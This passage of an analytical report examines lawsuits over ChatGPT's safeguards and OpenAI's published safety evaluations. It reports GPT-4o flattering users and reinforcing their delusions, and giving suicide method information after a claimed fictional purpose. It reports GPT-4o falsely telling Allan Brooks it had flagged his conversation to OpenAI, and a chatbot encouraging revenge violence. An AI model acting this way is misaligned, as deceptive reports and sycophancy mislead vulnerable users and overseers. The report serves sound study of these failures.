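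Retraining experiments support this explanation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced the drop that Laban and colleagues had found, then trained models to handle information that arrives piece by piece. The training recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the loss, and a little extra training extended the gains to new kinds of task. The main results were for arithmetic. Training a model to stay cautious with a frightened or angry user may be harder, because there is no answer key to grade it against.

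### The arithmetic of repeated chances

A safeguard that fails on 1 per cent of risky questions, and never weakens, will probably fail at least once in a hundred attempts. Over 300 independent questions, the chance of at least one unsafe answer rises to

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or about 95 per cent. The first failure is about as likely to come in the first 69 questions as later. A large number of conversations therefore does not show that safeguards weakened.

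If they do weaken, and the risk climbs steadily from almost nothing on the first question to 2 per cent on the last, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is again about 95 per cent, and the user can again expect about three. But three-quarters of the failures should fall among the last 150 questions, compared with half if the risk is constant.

Even a complete log might not show whether the model became less safe as the conversation grew longer. Suppose the log contained three unsafe answers, all in the second half. The chance of that would be one in eight if the risk were constant, and about 42 per cent if it were rising. The pattern would therefore be 3 to 4 times as likely if the risk were rising. That is modest evidence, although the log would look damning in court.

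In real use, answers are not independent, particularly within a thread, where one unsafe answer can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, where the first answer in a thread determined all the rest, 300 questions split into ten threads of 30 would give the user only ten independent chances of an unsafe answer, and the probability of getting any would fall to about 10 per cent. The unsafe answers would then come up to 30 in a row, and a reader who saw only that thread might conclude that the model always gave unsafe answers.

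People also tend to save and publish the worst exchanges. Moore and colleagues chose conversation excerpts for their harmful replies, then had GPT-4o answer again at the same points. It helped with harm in 6.7 per cent of the new replies, compared with 11.7 per cent of the originals, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The researchers expected this gap because of how they had chosen the excerpts. The Gates screenshots may likewise make unsafe answers look more common than they were.

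## The Raine case and OpenAI's admission about long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 in the San Francisco court where James Gates filed his suit fourteen months later. Like Gates, they blame GPT-4o. On the day they sued, OpenAI admitted in a public post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, which is half of the explanation proposed for the Gates case.

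### Seven months of conversations

According to his parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam began by asking ChatGPT for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late in 2024 he told it that he felt lonely and unhappy, and in December he said that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people found comfort in similar thoughts.

His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, sometimes adding details of crisis services, and encouraged him to confide in it rather than in his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it told him his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In late March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was wise not to open up to her for now.

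ChatGPT did sometimes resist. In one exchange that March, it answered a question with crisis resources. Adam replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT gave him the information. It had already told him it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. As with protective framing, the model accepted a harmless purpose it couldn't check. The safeguard failed in a single turn, although by then Adam had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide for months.

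Lawyers for Adam's parents counted 213 mentions of suicide in his messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. The gap is less damning than it looks, because ChatGPT's messages are usually longer and a referral to a suicide hotline would normally add to its total. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates the probability that a message contains harmful material. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They would probably have increased even if the share of worrying messages had not, because Adam was also using ChatGPT more. He averaged 3.7 hours a day by March, and he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

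*Raine v. OpenAI* presents the scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but does not explain how the lawyers got them. OpenAI offers a moderation tool to software developers, so the lawyers may have run the chats through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it knew. The most serious warning was the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died. The software gave it a self-harm score of zero, although the surrounding messages made its meaning clear.

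The lawyers describe "thousands of chats", which suggests many threads rather than one very long one. ChatGPT's saved memories included Raine's age and his description of it as his "primary lifeline". OpenAI didn't announce the broader memory feature until 10 April, the day before he died, so for nearly the whole period a new thread would have started with a few notes about him and little of what he had said before. The case is strong evidence that ChatGPT could fail a user over months, but weaker evidence that its safeguards became less reliable within a single thread.

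Like Jane Doe, the Raines accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. Their lawyers say they will prove it, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025). The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. They also accuse OpenAI of testing GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages. By their reading of the GPT-5 System Card, GPT-4o had a perfect score on single requests for self-harm instructions but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer tests were probably harder in other ways. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it builds its newer benchmarks around cases that its models were not yet handling well.

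### What OpenAI conceded

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages over a long period.

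OpenAI thus attributed the problem to the model itself, rather than to users who deliberately trick it or to the separate software that is supposed to block unsafe replies. It also admitted that this software sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, but listed that as a different problem.

In its admission, OpenAI didn't say how often the safeguards fail or after how many messages the risk rises. Its wording would fit a fall in reliability from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent or from 99 to 60. "A long period of time" could mean one night or months of returning to the same thread. OpenAI also didn't explain whether length alone weakens the safeguards or whether the conversation has to be distressing, though independent tests suggest that content usually matters more.

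OpenAI also wrote in the post that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, which implies that it could not yet rely on ChatGPT to do so. If the Gates exchanges took place in many short threads, this part of the post may be more relevant than the sentence about degradation in long conversations.

The example also concerns self-harm, whereas Gates alleges a plan to kill someone else. His lawyers could point out that OpenAI referred to "safety training" in general, and OpenAI could answer that the whole passage was about people in distress. OpenAI discussed plans to harm others elsewhere in the post, as a problem of detection. When its systems detect such a plan, a small team reviews the conversation. The team can ban the account and may inform the police if it judges the threat imminent. OpenAI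 did not say whether detection becomes less reliable in long conversations.

ChatGPT already reminded people to take a break during very long sessions, but users wouldn't learn from such a reminder that the answers may be getting less safe.

### What OpenAI knew during the alleged Gates conversations

Police allege that Cheryl Gates researched drugs and poisons on ChatGPT between 8 July and 29 September 2025. OpenAI published its admission seven weeks into that period. By then, the dates James Gates gives for the two alleged poisonings had both passed, so a warning that day would have come too late to prevent either.

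OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, so it must have known before it published the post, but it did not say how long before. Knowledge of a defect can affect a company's legal liability, and internal test results and incident reports could show whether OpenAI knew by 8 July. If it had known since the spring, Gates could argue that it knowingly left the fault in a product that millions of people used for personal advice. That argument would cover only the last few weeks if OpenAI found out in August.

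Those last weeks pose another problem for Gates, because by then GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default and only paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o. But OpenAI did not limit its admission to GPT-4o. Nearly three weeks after GPT-5's release, it described the weakness in the present tense and wrote that it was still strengthening its safeguards for long conversations.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chat history showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he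 trusted in his last weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

The hundred referrals show that the safeguards worked at least some of the time. But a chatbot that gives the hotline number early and an unsafe answer later, as OpenAI's own August post describes, could also make a hundred referrals. The dates of the referrals would be more informative than the total. If referrals became rarer as Adam's messages became more desperate, that would support the theory that the safeguards degraded. His parents also allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and dangerous information together. If so, a referral doesn't mean the reply was safe.

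OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to the Guardian, as quoted by PC Gamer. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with the August post, in which OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond safely to people who want to hurt themselves. The evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years is a more serious argument because it bears on whether he would have died without ChatGPT. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability and that ChatGPT had given Adam "a last pep talk".

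In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. If the court releases the rest, researchers could check whether ChatGPT became less careful within individual threads or gave unsafe answers near the start of new ones. The excerpts in the complaint are not enough to check this.

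More lawsuits have followed, and a California court has coordinated several of the cases into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs filed new suits against the company, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

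### Changes to ChatGPT in autumn 2025

The Raines asked the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when a user discusses suicide methods, and to make it alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They argue that OpenAI could easily make ChatGPT end these conversations because it already refuses requests for copyrighted text. But copyrighted text such as song lyrics is much easier to recognize than suicidal intent, and ending the chat could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents that autumn. Its other measures are mostly meant to make the replies safer while the conversation continues.

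One of these measures is to switch models in the middle of a conversation. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a model that reasons before it answers, whichever model the user had selected. The system was running by late October. Even if it had been running in July, it might not have helped in the Gates case, because a calm question about a garden plant might not show signs of distress.

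OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October and published its main figures for long conversations that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. The test used difficult conversations, based on real situations, in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI selected conversations where a model was likely to fail, so ordinary users should see a lower failure rate. OpenAI did not define "reliability" in the post or say how many turns counted as long.

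Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with each other on what a good answer was 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported four months later, that would be about 1.35 million people.

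OpenAI's addendum gives scores on hard test cases before and after the October update. The share of acceptable replies to users with signs of delusion or mania rose from 27 to 93 per cent, but for requests involving violent wrongdoing, the kind Gates complains about, it rose only from 78 to 83 per cent. The earlier scores are for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August, which was ChatGPT's default for the last six weeks of the alleged Gates conversations.

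### How OpenAI tests long conversations

OpenAI's early tests gave a model a finished conversation and graded its next reply. According to the company's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these conversations were typically very long and contained bad replies from older models. Such tests can show whether a new model recovers from earlier mistakes in a conversation, but not whether it would have made those mistakes itself. Nicholls and colleagues ran a similar test with Lee's delusions.

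In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI grades every reply from the model, and the score is the share that comply with its policies. The table gives the self-harm scores from the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). "Instant" models answer quickly, while "Thinking" models reason before answering.

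| Generation | Instant model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.842 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.924 | None released |
| GPT-5.4 | None released | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.913 | Not in these tests |

The Thinking models improved with each release, but the Instant models peaked at GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm. Small differences in scores mean little, because OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model and results vary from run to run. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, scored 0.920 in March and 0.976 in May.

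These scores also can't show whether safety declines during a conversation, since they combine early and late replies. With a score of 0.913, nearly 9 per cent of replies broke the rules. Those replies could be spread evenly or all come near the end, as one would expect from the August admission. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the score for each turn. The simulated conversations cover self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but not plans to hurt someone else.

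To test ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply in each of a sample of real conversations without identifying details. OpenAI estimated that 27 replies in a million would break its rules on self-harm and 229 in a million would break its rules on violent wrongdoing, before any other safeguard was applied. Most people never ask ChatGPT for help with violence, so these rates are weak evidence of what happens to someone who does.

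### Connecting the warning signs

OpenAI described a related problem with violence in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April. It wrote that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. Gates alleges something similar about the questions on poisons, detection and shops. This problem differs from degradation, because a model could fail to connect the questions even if its training held up throughout the conversation.

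OpenAI described its remedy, the "safety summary", in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). A model trained for the purpose writes a short factual note about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consider the note in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, retains them for a limited time, and uses them only for serious risks.

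| Test | Improvement, suicide and self-harm | Improvement, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The figures measure how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response after OpenAI's changes. They are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. In long conversations about harming others, for example, a 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent, or from 80 to about 93 per cent. The larger gain across several conversations makes sense, because without a summary the model might have no information from the earlier ones.

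OpenAI has since tested a safeguard of this kind, which it calls "safety context", with a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. It reports significant gains on all the tests, both with and without the safeguard.

A summary is only as good as the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a user has said that her husband may poison her, a summary might record as fact that she is in danger from him, which would make a later question about poisons look more innocent. In a case like the one Gates describes, a useful summary would have to record that the user claimed to be in danger and that she also asked what an autopsy would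 detect.

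## Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg: two other users of GPT-4o

Outsiders have read all of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, but the public can't read Adam Raine's full chat history or the Gates threads. Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, spent three weeks of May 2025 believing that he and GPT-4o had made a mathematical breakthrough. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, came to believe that his mother was spying on him, and ChatGPT agreed. He killed her and himself in August 2025. The Brooks transcript is the better record of how GPT-4o could sustain a false belief. Soelberg's story is closer to the one Gates tells because both involve a supposed enemy in the family.

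### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his own lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi, and it gave a correct and ordinary answer. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, it called this "incredibly insightful". He then worked with ChatGPT on a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested that it might explain some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics.

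ChatGPT then told Brooks the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play. ChatGPT replied that it was not, that he wasn't hallucinating, and that he had already cracked real encryption keys. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day.

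On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was having a manic episode. ChatGPT assured Brooks that he was not manic or delusional, and said his brother had not seen what Brooks had. It helped him write warnings to organizations including the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and recommended that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. When nobody answered, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

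The flattery seems to have started within the first few exchanges about mathematics, so it didn't depend on a long conversation. The dangerous advice came later, when the conversation covered more that ChatGPT could get wrong. By 19 May, ChatGPT would have had to contradict days of its own messages to side with the brother.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and his lawyers say that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Random variation between replies can't easily explain that. If each answer had independently had even a 10 per cent chance of being honest, the chance of 50 reassurances in a row would have been

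0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. Either GPT-4o would have reassured almost anyone who asked, or the text already in the conversation made an honest answer very unlikely. An experimenter could tell these apart by putting his questions to GPT-4o in an empty thread.

Brooks came close to running that test himself. He described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and he stopped believing in them. But Gemini was another company's model and also had none of the conversation history, so his experience doesn't show whether it would have given such a skeptical answer after three weeks of the same conversation.

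Brooks was probably using the March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had just restored. That version was probably still the default in July, when police say Cheryl Gates began asking about drugs, so his transcript is a better guide to how ChatGPT behaved that summer than the absurd compliments that users posted online in April.

### Adler's reading of the transcript

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the whole exchange of more than a million words, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reported his findings. The exchange was far too long for GPT-4o's context window, so for much of the three weeks ChatGPT must have been working from recent messages, perhaps with notes from its memory feature. The complaint also refers to several separate conversations, so the million words were probably not all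 in one thread.

When Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, he asked it to report itself to OpenAI. Adler found that ChatGPT falsely claimed to be escalating the conversation for internal review and to have submitted "multiple critical flags". Adler knew from his old job that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability. The company confirmed that it had not.

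The false reports, like the earlier praise, were what Brooks wanted to hear. He had wanted to hear that his theory was real, and later that someone at OpenAI was dealing with the problem. The reports could be as harmful as the praise, because a person who thinks he has already raised the alarm may stop trying.

For the same reason, ChatGPT's confession deserves little weight. On 24 May, after some resistance, it admitted that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" and listed the meals Brooks had missed and the agencies he had contacted. His lawyers treat this list as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him, but ChatGPT could have taken the facts from his own messages. An apology was also the most likely way to continue a conversation in which he was accusing ChatGPT of deceiving him. If the Gates logs contained a similar confession, it would be poor evidence of what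 went wrong.

Adler also found that people at OpenAI had missed the problem. Brooks wrote to the company's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. He got mostly generic replies, some about adjusting ChatGPT's personality settings. Nolan's article doesn't date these messages. If Brooks sent them soon after the conversation collapsed in late May, OpenAI had a detailed account of a long conversation going badly wrong several weeks before the first alleged poisoning of James Gates.

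Adler said OpenAI also had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could have detected that ChatGPT was excessively validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI's reply, as Nolan quotes it, did not mention the classifiers. It said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. If Adler is right, OpenAI could run the same classifiers on the Gates conversations to see whether ChatGPT became more agreeable as they went on.

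Adler recommended that chatbots gently encourage users to end long sessions and start again in a new thread. According to a Longreads summary, Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, told the New York Times that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that their replies have become absurd and correcting course. A new thread removes the absurd text, but ChatGPT's memory might put a summary of it back. Brooks's lawyers say that ChatGPT used stored memories to keep him engaged.

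### The chat logs of 19 users

Brooks's transcript is one case, and he was unusually persistent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

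The researchers drew up 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or encouraging violence. They had a Gemini model read each message along with the three before it and score how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most labels, but the most serious ones required a 9.

To check the results, members of the team coded 560 of the messages by hand. They agreed with the model 78 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57, about as high as the agreement among the human coders on a similar measure. The model's mistakes were mostly matches that the human coders rejected. They confirmed only 61 per cent of the matches it reported in the test sample, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

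The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages, according to the lower of two figures in the paper. In 37.5 per cent of messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, as ChatGPT did with Brooks.

The figures on violence are more relevant to the Gates case. Because the subject was sensitive, two of the researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed 82 of 133. The chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7 per cent of the confirmed messages. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged violence, with 17 per cent in one passage and a third in others. In one exchange, a user who thought an AI company had killed his "AI girlfriend" said that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and then take revenge with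 her beside him if he still wanted to.

By comparison, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 per cent of messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or assisted it after 9.9 per cent. They seem to have been better prepared for users who were a danger to themselves than to others. But there were only 82 violent messages, from so few people that one or two users could have greatly affected the result.

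#### Longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at what kinds of message came before long conversations. For each message they predicted how many more would follow, using in outline the equation

log L = a + b·c + d·p,

where *L* is the number of messages still to come, *p* is the message's relative position in the conversation, and *c* is 1 if the message has a particular code and 0 if not. A message with the code then has, on average, *e^b* times as many messages after it as a message without it. For expressions of romantic interest, by either side, the multiplier was more than 2. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 1.5.

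The paper suggests that safeguards against such messages may weaken over many turns. But the calculation fits the reverse explanation at least as well, that people stay longer with a chatbot that says it loves them. Testing whether safeguards weaken in long conversations requires comparing a chatbot's early replies with its late ones, which the calculation doesn't do. The DelusionEval tests later made that comparison by restoring earlier messages.

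Most of the conversations were also fairly short, with a median of 14 messages, although the longest had 5,067. One user sent and received 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 19 months. If the Gates exchanges were similarly spread over many conversations, calling them "a long conversation" would be misleading.

#### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used nearly the same messages to ask whether the user or the chatbot was driving the delusions. In its model, every delusional message gives a push to the messages that follow, making them more likely to be delusional too. The push fades exponentially, so its strength after *t* turns is

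β·e^(−λt),

where *β* is its initial strength and *λ* is how quickly it fades. Its half-life, the number of turns it takes to lose half its strength, is ln 2/*λ*. The model estimates these values separately for each direction of influence.

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
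| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but the effect is nearly gone a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out much weaker but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the stronger of the two. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the statistical model made it fit the logs significantly worse, which is evidence that ChatGPT did more than repeat what its users already believed.

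The half-lives imply that ten turns after a chatbot endorses a delusion, only about 6 per cent of that message's direct influence on its own replies remains. Delusions persisted over long stretches because each new delusional message arrived before the influence of earlier ones had faded. On this model, a chatbot behaves badly at turn 300 because of what it and the user wrote in the last dozen turns, and it would largely recover if it interrupted the sequence of delusional messages for a dozen turns.

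The model establishes the order of events but not their cause. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional in a way that the chatbot's earlier messages happen to predict. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the decisive experiment, exposing people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, would be unethical.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

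Soelberg's case is the first in this report in which a chatbot allegedly turned a user against a relative whom the user then killed. Police say that in early August 2025 Soelberg, 56, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Greenwich, and then killed himself. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the videos.

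ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose. It affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him by putting psychedelic drugs through his car's vents. He and ChatGPT expressed love for each other, a pattern that also appears throughout the 19 logs.

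First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco on 11 December 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with another wrongful death suit* (2025) gives the case name as *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*. The defendants include Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. The suit was the first to blame a chatbot for a homicide.

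The estate's central claim is that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust only ChatGPT. It allegedly told him that delivery drivers, shop workers, police officers and friends were working against him, and that names printed on soda cans were threats. The estate says ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. Unlike Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, Soelberg was already unstable when he began using GPT-4o, according to the estate.

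OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings. Its first statement did not address the merits of the claims.

Collins and colleagues point out that the public chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. The missing conversations could change the case. Soelberg may have told ChatGPT what he intended, and it may have encouraged him, or urged him to stop and given him a crisis line number. He may also never have mentioned it. OpenAI's refusal doesn't show which of these happened, because a company might protect a dead user's private messages whatever they contained.

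Like the screenshots in a legal complaint, the videos are a selection, but this one was made by Soelberg, who believed what ChatGPT was telling him. He had no reason to make it look dangerous, which makes the replies he showed more credible. He did have strong reason to leave out replies that told him he was wrong or ill. The videos are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT endorsed his suspicion of his mother, but almost no evidence that it never advised him to see a doctor.

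### How the two cases compare with Gates

| | Brooks | Soelberg | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief reinforced | Yes, a mathematical discovery | Yes, a conspiracy that included his mother | Alleged, but the truth of her fears is in dispute |
| Named person cast as an enemy | No | Yes, his mother | Alleged, her husband |
| Practical help | Yes, with warnings to the authorities | None reported with the killing | Alleged, with a plan to poison him |
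| Full logs available | Yes, to outside readers | No | Not publicly |

Anyone with the right training could have checked that Brooks's belief was false, and Soelberg's belief about his car's vents was obviously bizarre. The fears that Cheryl Gates allegedly described were ordinary, since husbands do sometimes spy on their wives and hide money from them. A chatbot trained to recognize delusions about messiahs and secret agents could easily miss a false belief of this kind.

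ChatGPT helped turn Soelberg against a particular person, which it didn't do with Brooks. Its messages to Brooks presented his brother as someone who didn't understand yet, and it offered to help write a simple explanation for the brother. Gates's claim that ChatGPT strengthened his wife's suspicions of him is plausible given what it told Soelberg, who also thought that a close relative was spying on him and might poison him.

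These two cases give much less support to the claim that ChatGPT then helped her plan a murder. The practical help it gave Brooks was with writing to security agencies, which embarrassed him but endangered no one. No public evidence shows that it helped with violence in the Soelberg case. The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods is a closer parallel, although the person at risk there was the user.

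Adler used the full logs of Brooks's conversations to establish that ChatGPT's reports to OpenAI were invented, and anyone with the transcript can check whether it failed all 50 of Brooks's reality checks. Without full logs, nobody outside OpenAI can check Soelberg's conversations in the same way.

Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree. When a user edits a message or asks for another reply, a new branch begins and the old one remains in the exported file. The export can also contain messages that are hidden from the user but influence the visible reply. Investigators in the Gates case would need the whole tree, because a screenshot shows only one branch. If a user had received a refusal and regenerated the reply until she got a different one, the screenshot would show only the final reply.

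### The selection problem

Brooks and Soelberg became known because things went badly for them. Someone who told GPT-4o that his mother was spying on him, and was persuaded to see a doctor, would have no reason to sue and would not appear in the news. The known cases can show that a pattern occurs but not how often, because nobody has counted the conversations that ended well.

The same is true of the 19 logs. Their owners came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The paper states that its sample is not representative, so the sycophancy in 70 per cent of the replies in these logs does not show that ordinary users see it that often.

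Counting lawsuits doesn't solve the problem, because the number of suits depends on how many people each event hurt and how many of them found a lawyer, as well as on what ChatGPT did. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers by September 2026. But 30 of them were new suits about a single event, the school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

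Estimates of how many people are affected differ enormously. In October 2025, Nolan reported that researchers knew of at least 17 people who had fallen into delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations. The same month, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Neither figure is the number of people whom ChatGPT has made delusional, because the first covers only reported cases and the second includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people whom it may have helped.

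Selection makes known cases look more damning than they are. Suppose a million people complain to a chatbot about their partners, and it takes the user's side in half of the conversations. Twenty of these people later attack their partners, and the chatbot had no influence on any of them. About ten of their logs will still show it siding against the victim. Those ten cases will lead to lawsuits and news stories, while the other ten will look like ordinary domestic violence.

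If the chatbot had taken the attacker's side in all 20 logs, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in a million. But someone would have to find all 20 logs to learn this, including any in which the chatbot gave good advice, and not just read the ten that reached the courts.

Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful incidents and on borderline cases with no reported harm. For Gates, the most useful data would be a random sample of conversations in which users told ChatGPT that they were afraid of a partner. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to draw that sample. Researchers could use it to count how often ChatGPT accepted the story, how often it then answered a dangerous question, and whether either became more common in longer threads.

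## Other explanations, and what Gates must prove about the cause

The answers Gates complains about could have explanations other than sycophancy and long conversations. ChatGPT might have accepted what a frightened wife told it, or one version of the model might have answered too readily no matter who was asking. OpenAI might have had no system that connected one question with the next. The user might also have already made up her mind and used ChatGPT like a search engine. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things in the full logs. They also affect the lawsuit differently, because Gates has to prove that a fault in ChatGPT caused his injury.

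### A frightened spouse's question

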